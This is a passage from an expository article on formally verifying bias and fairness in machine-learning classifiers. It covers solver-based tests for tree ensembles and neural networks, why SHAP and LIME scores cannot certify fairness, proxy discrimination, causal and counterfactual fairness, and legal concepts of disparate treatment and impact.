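The solver found bias in 108 of the 110 tests. The two exceptions were COMPAS models tested for the race category "Other". These times therefore mostly measure how quickly a solver finds a pair, and give little evidence of how long it takes to prove that none exists.

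Nothing in the training discouraged the use of protected features, so the result is not surprising. But using them was not always necessary to fit the data. All ten Ricci models were biased, even though an unbiased model could have fitted the Ricci data perfectly, because any people of different races who had the same unprotected features also had the same outcome.

Ignatiev and colleagues show how this can happen with invented records of five students. The two students who enjoy a hike are of one gender, and the other three are of the other. A standard learning algorithm produced a tree that tests only gender, since that one test is enough to separate the two groups. A tree that predicts a hike when it is sunny and there are no classes fits the records equally well.

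### Larger tree ensembles

Solvers have since tested much larger models. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking whether changes to chosen features can reverse an ensemble's decision. A faster method from Varshney and colleagues handles ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. A tree of that depth can have 256 endpoints, while the 2020 models had 50 trees per class with at most eight endpoints each. The newer method can also look for more realistic pairs of inputs, ones that resemble the training data.

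But these tools can cover fewer cases than the plain bias test. Naik and colleagues describe them as searching for decisions that reverse with high confidence, possibly after only a small change to the protected features. Even if no such reversal exists, decisions with scores close to the threshold may still reverse.

Other recent tools measure how widespread the bias is. The admissions classifier makes 20 unbiased decisions out of 32, or 62.5 percent. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) presents BoxQTE, a tool that computes this kind of percentage exactly. Because an ensemble divides the input space into boxes within which its output is constant, BoxQTE can use a solver to find pairs of boxes that prove bias, then add up the sizes of the affected regions.

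Zhao and colleagues tested boosted models with 50 trees of depth 3 on five data sets. BoxQTE finished all 25 runs within the 600-second limit, taking 131 seconds on average. Ten of these runs measured bias by allowing only protected features to differ, and the slowest of them took under four minutes. The others also allowed small differences in unprotected features, or did not distinguish between protected and unprotected features.

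Three of the ten plain runs took less than a tenth of a second, including those for race and gender on the Adult data. The models probably didn't use those features. But in the 2020 experiments, every Adult model was biased by both race and sex. A test result therefore applies to only one trained model, so an auditor has to repeat the test after retraining.

BoxQTE also gives upper and lower limits on the percentage of unbiased decisions while it is still running. If the upper limit falls below 100 percent, the model is certainly biased, even if the tool never finishes.

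Naik and colleagues count biased regions instead of measuring their size. Their tool, XCount, is designed to be within 10 percent of the true count at least 90 percent of the time. It solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths from 3 to 6. The best general-purpose counting program solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems in which the trees contained more than 400 different tests.

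These counts also leave out some bias, since the experiments included only changes that crossed exactly one of the model's thresholds and shifted its score by a minimum amount. They can still help developers compare models. On the Adult data, Naik and colleagues found that stronger regularization, which penalizes complex trees during training, generally reduced the number of biased regions with little effect on accuracy.

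### Neural networks and language models

Neural networks usually have no such boxes, so their tools divide the problem in other ways. Naik and colleagues describe a tool that removes neurons that stay inactive, leaving a smaller network for the solver. Another, FairQuant (2025), repeatedly splits the input space and tries to certify each part as fair or find bias in it. It stops after a set number of rounds and reports the remaining parts as undecided, meaning that they may or may not contain bias.

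Language models don't fit the theory directly. The test needs a fixed list of features, each with finitely many values, but a prompt is free text. Sex or ethnicity may appear in it as a pronoun or a name, or not at all. An auditor can impose a list of features with a template, such as a description of an applicant with five blanks to fill in. Five yes-or-no features give 32 prompts, and running them all shows whether the model is biased on that template, if it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Different wording could produce different answers.

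Running every prompt quickly becomes impractical, since 30 yes-or-no features give over a billion prompts. To avoid running them all, a solver would need an encoding of the model itself, which may have billions of weights. Checking any single pair of prompts is still easy, so an auditor may be able to prove that a language model is biased even when proving that it is unbiased is infeasible.

### What partial evidence proves

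For many large models, an auditor will have only partial evidence. If every combination of feature values is possible, the following rules apply:

| Evidence | What it proves |
|---|---|
| A set of characteristics without protected features guarantees the decision | The decision is unbiased |
| A minimal set that guarantees the decision contains a protected feature | The classifier is biased |
| A set that guarantees the decision contains a protected feature but may not be minimal | Nothing |
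| Two instances that differ only in protected features get different decisions | Both decisions and the classifier are biased |
| A random search finds no such pair | Bias may be rare, but it is not ruled out |

A set of features that shows a decision is unbiased doesn't have to be minimal. Robin's exam pass, first-time status, good grades and work experience guarantee admission whatever the hometown, although three of the four would be enough. The auditor can therefore fix all the unprotected features and check whether the decision can still change, without having to find a sufficient reason.

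Minimality does matter for proving bias. If a classifier admits everyone with good grades, then good grades and a rich hometown together also guarantee admission, even though the classifier ignores hometown. Any applicant's full description likewise guarantees the decision, and it always contains every protected feature.

Only the protected feature has to be indispensable. If a set of characteristics guarantees admission with the rich hometown but not without it, the set proves bias even if some of its other characteristics are unnecessary. The earlier proof for EGR relied only on R being indispensable.

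Ignatiev and colleagues give an example in which a bank refuses a loan to anyone who is unemployed or a woman. When the bank refuses an unemployed woman, that decision is not biased, because it would have refused an unemployed man too. But "woman" is, like "unemployed", a minimal guarantee of refusal, which proves that the bank's classifier is biased against employed women.

A random search can easily miss rare bias. Suppose there are 20 unprotected yes-or-no features, and the protected feature matters for only one of their 1,048,576 combinations. Ten thousand random checks would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding that combination. The search can still put a statistical limit on how common bias is. If 10,000 independent random cases reveal none, one can be 95 percent confident that bias affects fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases drawn in the same way.

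### Anchors, LIME and SHAP

These rules also help us judge how far to trust approximate explanations such as anchors, which make a decision highly likely but don't guarantee it. Darwiche and Hirth call an anchor "optimistic" if it lacks some of the characteristics in a sufficient reason, and "pessimistic" if it contains a whole sufficient reason plus unnecessary characteristics.

An optimistic anchor can hide bias. Consider applicants who passed the exam and have good grades, like Scott. The classifier rejects them only if they have applied before and don't come from a rich hometown. If 90 percent of them are first-time applicants and half of the rest come from rich hometowns, 95 percent get in. A method that requires 95 percent reliability could therefore explain Scott's admission by his exam and grades alone, although the decision is biased by his hometown. A pessimistic anchor can wrongly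 suggest bias by including a protected feature that plays no part in the decision.

An auditor can check an anchor by having a solver search for an instance that has all the anchor's characteristics but gets a different decision. If there is none, the anchor guarantees the decision, and the rules above apply.

LIME and SHAP are harder to use as evidence because they give each feature a score and don't identify a set of features that guarantees the decision. SHAP scores a feature by revealing the instance's features one at a time and measuring how much the model's expected output changes when that feature is revealed. It averages this change over all possible orders.

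Even an exactly computed SHAP score can be zero for a feature that affects every decision. Suppose a classifier has a protected feature X and three other yes-or-no features. It outputs the value of X if the other three are all equal, and the opposite value otherwise. Flipping X always reverses the decision, so all 16 decisions are biased.

Now suppose all combinations are equally likely, and calculate the score of X for the instance where all four features are true. The effect of X on the probability of a yes depends on when it is revealed:

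| Position of X in the order | Probability of a yes before | Probability of a yes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Third | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |

Each position is equally likely, so the average is exactly zero.

A score above zero doesn't prove bias either. Suppose a classifier admits all applicants with good grades and no others, regardless of hometown. Half of all applicants come from rich hometowns, and 90 percent of them have good grades, compared with 50 percent of the others. Learning that someone comes from a rich hometown raises their chance of admission from 70 to 90 percent, unless their grades are already known. The hometown therefore gets a SHAP score of 0.1, although it never affects a decision. This example uses the definition of SHAP in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*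 (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026). Versions that treat the features as independent would give the hometown a score of zero.

Developers can also deliberately fool these methods. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built discriminatory classifiers whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. Both methods test a model on artificial cases, many of which don't resemble real people. The classifiers detected such cases and applied an unbiased rule to them, but discriminated when a case looked real. A solver's search covers both realistic and artificial cases, so it would expose such a classifier if two realistic cases that differed only in a protected feature got different decisions.

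Popoola and Sheppard conclude from this and later work that explanations added after training can't certify that a model's reasoning is fair. This is true of scores from LIME and SHAP, but a solver with access to the full model can prove that none of its decisions are biased. Even without that access, an auditor can prove bias by finding two inputs that differ only in protected features but receive different decisions.

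### Formal feature attribution

It is also possible to derive scores from exact reasons. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, use a measure called formal feature attribution. A feature's score is the fraction of a decision's sufficient reasons that contain it, which is its Holler-Packel count divided by the number of reasons. For the three successful applicants, the scores are:

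| Applicant | Exam | First-time or repeat | Grades | Work experience | Hometown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Robin | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| April | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Unlike a SHAP score, this score proves that the classifier is biased whenever it is above zero for a protected feature, because the feature then belongs to at least one sufficient reason. If there is only one protected feature, the decision itself is biased exactly when that feature's score is 1.

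With several protected features, the scores may not be enough to tell whether a decision is biased. Suppose A and B are protected, and C and D are not. A decision with the sufficient reasons AB and CD is unbiased, because CD contains no protected feature. A decision with the reasons AC and BD is biased. All four features score 1/2 in both cases.

Exact scores also require the full list of sufficient reasons, which can be too long to compute, as it was for some decision trees in the 2022 benchmark. If the list is incomplete, the scores are only estimates. But once a protected feature appears in one exact reason, its final score can't be zero.

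## Can a classifier pass the test and still discriminate?

Suppose the college removes the hometown R from its formula and puts a zip code feature Z in its place. Z is true of applicants who live in certain favored areas:

[E and ((F and (G or W)) or (not F and Z))] or (G and Z and W)

Suppose 200 applicants have passed the exam and applied before, and half of them come from rich hometowns. Of the 100 from rich hometowns, 80 live in a favored area, compared with 20 of the other 100. For these applicants, the formula reduces to Z (living in a favored area), so the college admits 80 percent of those from rich hometowns and 20 percent of the rest.

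No decision is biased with respect to R, because R is no longer an input and so can't be in any sufficient reason. Taking constraints into account doesn't reveal bias either, because each group has 20 exceptions and every combination of hometown and zip code is therefore possible. The classifier thus meets all three of Cooper and Bousdira's standards.

The zip code is a proxy, an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected one. If an auditor treated it as protected too, the test would find 12 biased decisions among the 32, as it did for the original formula. But the auditor would have to know that Z is a proxy for R, which the formula doesn't show.

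### Group outcomes and the law

Statistical parity, one of the criteria that Popoola and Sheppard review, requires the same admission rate in every group. The gap between 80 and 20 percent violates it, even though the classifier passes the bias test. A classifier can also satisfy statistical parity and fail the bias test. For example, a college could admit applicants from rich hometowns who have good grades and applicants from other hometowns who don't, and reject everyone else. If half of each group has good grades, both groups have an admission rate of 50 percent, but every decision is biased.

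Other group criteria use the true outcome. Equalized odds compares admission rates only among people with the same outcome, such as those who would go on to graduate. Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same chance of success in every group. Popoola and Sheppard report that statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration can't all hold if the outcome is more common in one group than another. If 80 percent of one group would graduate and 40 percent of the other, a flawless predictor admits exactly those people and violates parity, since equal admission rates would require mistakes about at least one group.

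*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) summarizes two kinds of discrimination that US law distinguishes. Disparate treatment, or direct discrimination, means treating someone unfavorably because of a protected attribute such as race. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, means that a practice affects groups unequally without a justification such as business necessity, even if it never uses the attribute. The bias test concerns only disparate treatment. It resembles a question that a US court asked in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), about whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute on employment discrimination, may reach further. It makes a practice unlawful if race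 or sex was a motivating factor, "even though other factors also motivated the practice" (quoted in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*). That wording might cover a decision like the one on Robin, where the protected feature is in three of the five sufficient reasons but changing it would not change the decision.

### Looking for proxies in the reasons

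Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, try to find proxies with the same kind of reasons that the bias test uses. They begin with a set of constraints, which they call background knowledge. A feature q is a proxy for a protected feature p if there is some context, a condition that mentions neither of them, such that

- the background knowledge and the context don't determine p;
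- they do determine p once q has a certain value;
- someone who fits the context and has that value of q can exist.

Under one definition, a sufficient reason is a "factor of proxy discrimination" if it doesn't contain the protected feature but all the real people it covers have the same value of that feature. A decision then counts as biased if each of its sufficient reasons either contains the protected feature or is such a factor.

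In their view, a biased decision in this sense can still be fair. Fairness depends on aptitude, a quality that matters for the task and doesn't depend on group membership, though it may appear differently in each group's data. The analyst sorts the features into three sets: protected features, base features (which mean the same in every group), and "equivalence" features (which may differ between groups). A mapping then pairs each explanation in one group with a counterpart in the other that has the same base features and is supposed to express the same aptitude. A decision is fair if at least one of its explanations has a counterpart that leads to the same decision.

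One case study uses the German credit data, simplified to ten yes-or-no features, with gender as the protected feature. A single-layer neural network was trained to predict whether an applicant is a good credit risk, and its weights were encoded for a solver. The constraint that no single woman asks for credit to buy a car was learned from the data.

The network rates Yahya, a man, a good risk. The explanation for this decision consists of five characteristics, including that he is single and wants a car. Under the constraint, only men can have both of these characteristics, so Sonna and Grastien conclude that the decision is biased through a proxy. They then treat purpose and marital status as equivalence features and construct a counterpart, a woman who isn't single but has the same age, savings and loan duration codes. The network rates her a good risk too, so they conclude that the decision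 on Yahya is fair.

Neither conclusion is secure. The paper's appendix includes an explanation for another applicant, Hawa, whose characteristics conflict with the constraint. In the table, a 1 means that a numerical feature is above its median or that a categorical feature has its most common value.

| | Gender | Age | Savings | Duration | Car | Single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahya's explanation | any | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
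| The counterpart | woman | 1 | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |
| Hawa | woman | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Hawa is a single woman who wants a car. She has all five characteristics in Yahya's explanation, and the network also rates her a good risk. If she can exist, the explanation covers women and isn't a factor of proxy discrimination. Otherwise, the charge of bias is based on the records containing no such women, since the network would have approved them.

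The definition of a biased decision also requires checking all the explanations, but the case study gives only one for Yahya. If another explanation applied to both men and women, the decision would not be biased.

The method's need for exact constraints is a more general problem. Sonna and Grastien prove that there are no proxies if the protected feature doesn't appear in the background knowledge. In the zip code example, no exact rule connects Z to R, so their method would find no proxy despite the difference between 80 and 20 percent. Learning constraints from data makes this worse, because a small sample can produce a rule that one new applicant would break, and a strong correlation with a few exceptions produces no rule.

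Whether a decision counts as fair depends heavily on how the analyst sorts the features, even when the classifier stays the same. For example, a repeat applicant from a rich hometown passed the exam and lives in a favored area, but has neither good grades nor work experience. The only sufficient reason for admission is E(not F)Z, meaning that the applicant passed the exam, is not a first-time applicant, and lives in a favored area. If zip code is a base feature, the counterpart from another hometown also lives in a favored area and is admitted, so the decision is fair. If zip code is an equivalence feature, the counterpart may live outside the favored areas and be rejected, so the decision is unfair.

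Sonna and Grastien also assume that the mapping is one-to-one, so that every aptitude has exactly one expression in each group. They suggest guaranteeing this by supposing infinitely many extra features that the classifier ignores. This satisfies the assumption mathematically, but it doesn't help an analyst find out which men and women are equally creditworthy, and the case study provides no evidence on that.

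### Causal definitions of fairness

If hometown influences where people live, an applicant with a different hometown might have had a different zip code too. A causal model describes such influences with equations that give each feature in terms of its causes, including background factors that nobody observes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use these models to define fairness for an individual. They compute what would have happened in three steps:

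1. Infer the person's background factors from the features they actually have.
2. Set the protected feature to another value.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it, including the prediction.

Let A be the protected feature, X the other observed features, U the background factors and Ŷ the prediction. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every output y and every alternative value a′,

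P(Ŷ with A set to a is y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ is y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides condition on the same actual person, and only the value given to A in the second step differs.

One causal model that fits the zip code example has three types of people. Sixty percent live in a favored area only if they come from a rich hometown, 20 percent live in one regardless, and 20 percent never do. So 80 percent of applicants from rich hometowns live in a favored area, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Of the 80 successful applicants from rich hometowns, 60 would have lived elsewhere and been rejected if their hometown had not been rich. Each of the 80 therefore has a 75 percent chance of rejection in the counterfactual case, so the classifier is not counterfactually fair.

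But other causal models fit the same figures. Perhaps 80 percent of people live in a favored area only if they come from a rich hometown, and the other 20 percent only if they don't. Changing the hometown would then reverse every decision in the group. Or family wealth might influence both hometown and zip code, while neither influences the other. Changing the hometown alone would then change nothing, and the classifier would be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues anticipate this last case, arguing that the causes of a protected feature should normally be protected too. For example, someone who protects race should also protect the mother's race. An auditor who follows this advice would protect family wealth, but would still have to know the causal model.

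The simplest way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only features that the protected feature doesn't influence, directly or through others. Cooper and Bousdira turn this into a logical rule they call fairness through causal independence. They draw an arrow from each feature to those it influences, and treat every feature reachable from a protected one as protected. The ordinary bias test, or one of their standards for constraints, can then use the larger set of protected features. With an arrow from hometown to zip code, the test finds the 12 biased decisions. In some cases the rule avoids protecting too much. For example, if sex is protected, the rule also protects maternity leave but not employment.

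In other cases it protects nearly everything. If growing up in a rich hometown improves people's grades, exam results and chances of finding work, only first-time status remains unprotected. The college would then have to admit everyone, nobody, only first-time applicants or only repeat applicants.

Some causal definitions therefore allow resolving variables, which are features that a protected feature influences in a way practitioners accept as legitimate. A standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44 percent of men and 35 percent of women. Rates within departments were roughly equal, and the overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. If department choice is a resolving variable, the gap is not evidence of discrimination. Cooper and Bousdira leave it to experts in each field to decide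 which variables qualify. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that once a feature counts as legitimate, these definitions don't limit how much of the protected feature's influence can pass through it. A bank that could justify some use of zip codes could then use them to exclude a racial group, a practice known as redlining.

### Discrimination induced by removing a feature

Grabowicz and colleagues address this by comparing a new model with the one it replaces. They distinguish three kinds of discrimination:

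- Direct: the protected feature itself changes the decision while the other features stay fixed, and the law forbids this influence.
- Indirect: another feature changes the decision, and its relationship with the protected one isn't legally acceptable.
- Induced: a new model changes the influence of a feature associated with the protected one, compared with a process that was free of the first two kinds.

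For a classifier with fixed outputs, the first kind is the bias test plus a legal judgment. Examining the new model alone can't reveal the third kind.

In their example, a discriminatory model sets a loan's interest rate at a base rate minus the applicant's relative salary minus z, where z is positive for white applicants and negative for others. If engineers drop z and refit the model to the same data, the new formula instead subtracts r times a zip code score, where r is the correlation between zip code and race. The stronger the correlation, the more the new model discriminates through the zip code, which had no influence on the original rate.

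A learning algorithm trained on the old decisions without access to R could have produced the college's zip code formula. For the 200 repeat applicants who passed the exam, the old decision was the same as R, and Z agrees with R for 160 of them. Z therefore reproduces 80 percent of the old decisions in this group.

Grabowicz and colleagues propose fitting the model with the protected feature included and then averaging its output over that feature's values. The averaged model no longer needs the protected feature, and the other features keep their original influence. For the 200 repeat applicants, the old model outputs 1 for a rich hometown and 0 otherwise, so averaging gives everyone a score of 1/2, whatever their zip code. The college would have to choose among them another way, but it would no longer favor one group over the other. The method doesn't require a causal model of how hometown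 and zip code are related, but someone must decide which of the remaining influences are legitimate. If discrimination has already affected an input, such as a salary, the researchers recommend correcting that input first.

### Changing an input and changing a life

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) uses a loan example to show how far the two kinds of change can differ. A bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 reaches only 200,000. If savings stay fixed, the applicant needs an income above 100,000. But in this example, savings equal 30 percent of income plus an initial deposit of 2,500. An income of 85,000 would raise savings to 28,000 and bring the total to 225,000, so any income above 85,000 is enough.

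The smaller figure is correct only if the applicant keeps the savings. An applicant who earned 90,000 but spent the savings would be refused. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to name the features that nobody may interfere with.

The sufficient reasons of Darwiche and Hirth don't need this addition, because they guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. Beckers calls this direct sufficiency. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for the loan. An income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 are sufficient only in a weaker sense. They normally produce savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, but the total falls to 150,000 if the applicant spends 20,000 of the savings.

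Constraints can hide the difference. In the same example, people rent a safe-deposit box at the bank exactly when their savings exceed a million. With this rule as a constraint, having a box is a sufficient reason for approval, since everyone with a box gets a loan. But renting a box wouldn't help anyone get a loan.

Beckers proves that if no input influences another, the different notions of sufficiency coincide, as do the corresponding notions of counterfactual dependence. Under that condition, which Beckers says rarely holds, changing the hometown on the application has the same effect as changing it in the applicant's life.

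Even comparing whole lives can miss discrimination. In another of Beckers's examples, a company hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy rejects all religious candidates and Cindy rejects all the others. Nobody gets the job, so changing a candidate's religion never changes the outcome, and the process is counterfactually fair and passes the bias test. Yet Billy rejected the religious candidates for their religion. Beckers proposes to define fairness by what actually caused the decision, and by this definition the process is unfair. An auditor would have to examine the steps inside the process to discover this, because its inputs and outputs are the same as those of a company that isn't hiring.

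### Can race or sex change on its own?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to an assumption of the causal definitions called modularity, which is that each arrow in a causal diagram is a separate mechanism that one could alter without changing the others. In the Berkeley diagram, sex influences department choice, and both influence admission. Modularity implies that one could break the link between sex and department choice without changing what sex means.

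Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with religion. Believing in papal infallibility and attending Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of being Catholic, so without them the category would be different. They argue that what sex means in society likewise includes the facts that more men than women apply to study mathematics and that people associate the subject with men. On this view, there is no "sex on its own" whose effect a researcher could isolate.

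They also argue that the supposed side effects of a category are what make acting on it discriminatory. An admissions officer who turns away people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and unkind. But this isn't the kind of wrong that people worry about with race or sex, because attached earlobes have no social significance. If schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, and others expected less of them, the same act would become discrimination.

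In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) concludes that no counterfactual comparison can detect discrimination by itself, because the word "discrimination" both describes an act and condemns it. Applying the word therefore requires an account of what makes up a category such as race and a moral theory of fair treatment. In *Is race a cause?*, Marcellesi (2013) defends treating race as a cause, arguing that racial discrimination can't be explained otherwise. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes a common compromise, which is to imagine changing how the discriminator perceives a person's race, not the race itself.

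The bias test can be defended in a similar way. It compares two inputs to a function, and it doesn't require a person whose race changes while the rest of their life stays the same. A classifier has no access to anyone's race beyond the value in the data. As Grabowicz and colleagues point out, a model's inputs cause its predictions even if the model misrepresents causes in the world. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can tell a decision-maker about a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and observe the result, but they deny that this isolates the effect of Catholicism.

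This reply is sound, but it limits what the test can prove. The test can show that a decision is biased, meaning that it depends on the protected input, but not that this dependence is wrongful, as the earlobe example shows. The objection also applies fully to the choice of protected features. If choosing mathematics is part of what sex means socially, a classifier that rewards this choice may be acting on sex even though it doesn't use the column labeled "sex". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore doubt the usual grounds for separating direct from indirect discrimination. This also matters in court. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, and that if the two are equivalent, studies of this effect could establish or discredit legal claims.

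### When using a protected feature may be fair

The bias test can also label an arguably fair classifier as biased. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that wants to charge more for aggressive driving, which it can't observe. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more likely than other drivers to be aggressive or have accidents.

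To put numbers on this, let a driver's preference for red be their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to the group. A member and a non-member who both have an aggressiveness of 2 then have preferences of 3 and 2. If the insurer bases its price on the preference alone, the member pays more for the same risk. If it subtracts 1 for members of the group, both pay the same. The two ways of changing race give opposite verdicts on these rules:

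| Pricing rule | Change only the race input | Change race in the causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for red | price stays the same | price changes |
| Preference for red, minus 1 for members | price changes | price stays the same |

The first rule passes the bias test but fails counterfactual fairness, while the second fails the bias test but satisfies counterfactual fairness. Using race here removes an advantage that ignoring race would create. The averaging method of Grabowicz and colleagues doesn't remove this advantage by itself, because it replaces the correction with the same constant for everyone. The insurer would first have to correct the preference for red, which again requires information about race.

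Sonna and Grastien draw a similar conclusion from Yahya's case, that bias may sometimes be necessary for fairness. The insurance example supports this conclusion better, because it states its causal assumptions and doesn't depend on a doubtful constraint. But the argument depends entirely on those assumptions being true. If the insurer were wrong and members of the group did drive more aggressively, subtracting 1 would undercharge them for their risk. Even if the assumptions were correct, the second rule could be unlawful, because the law often forbids using race in a decision at all.
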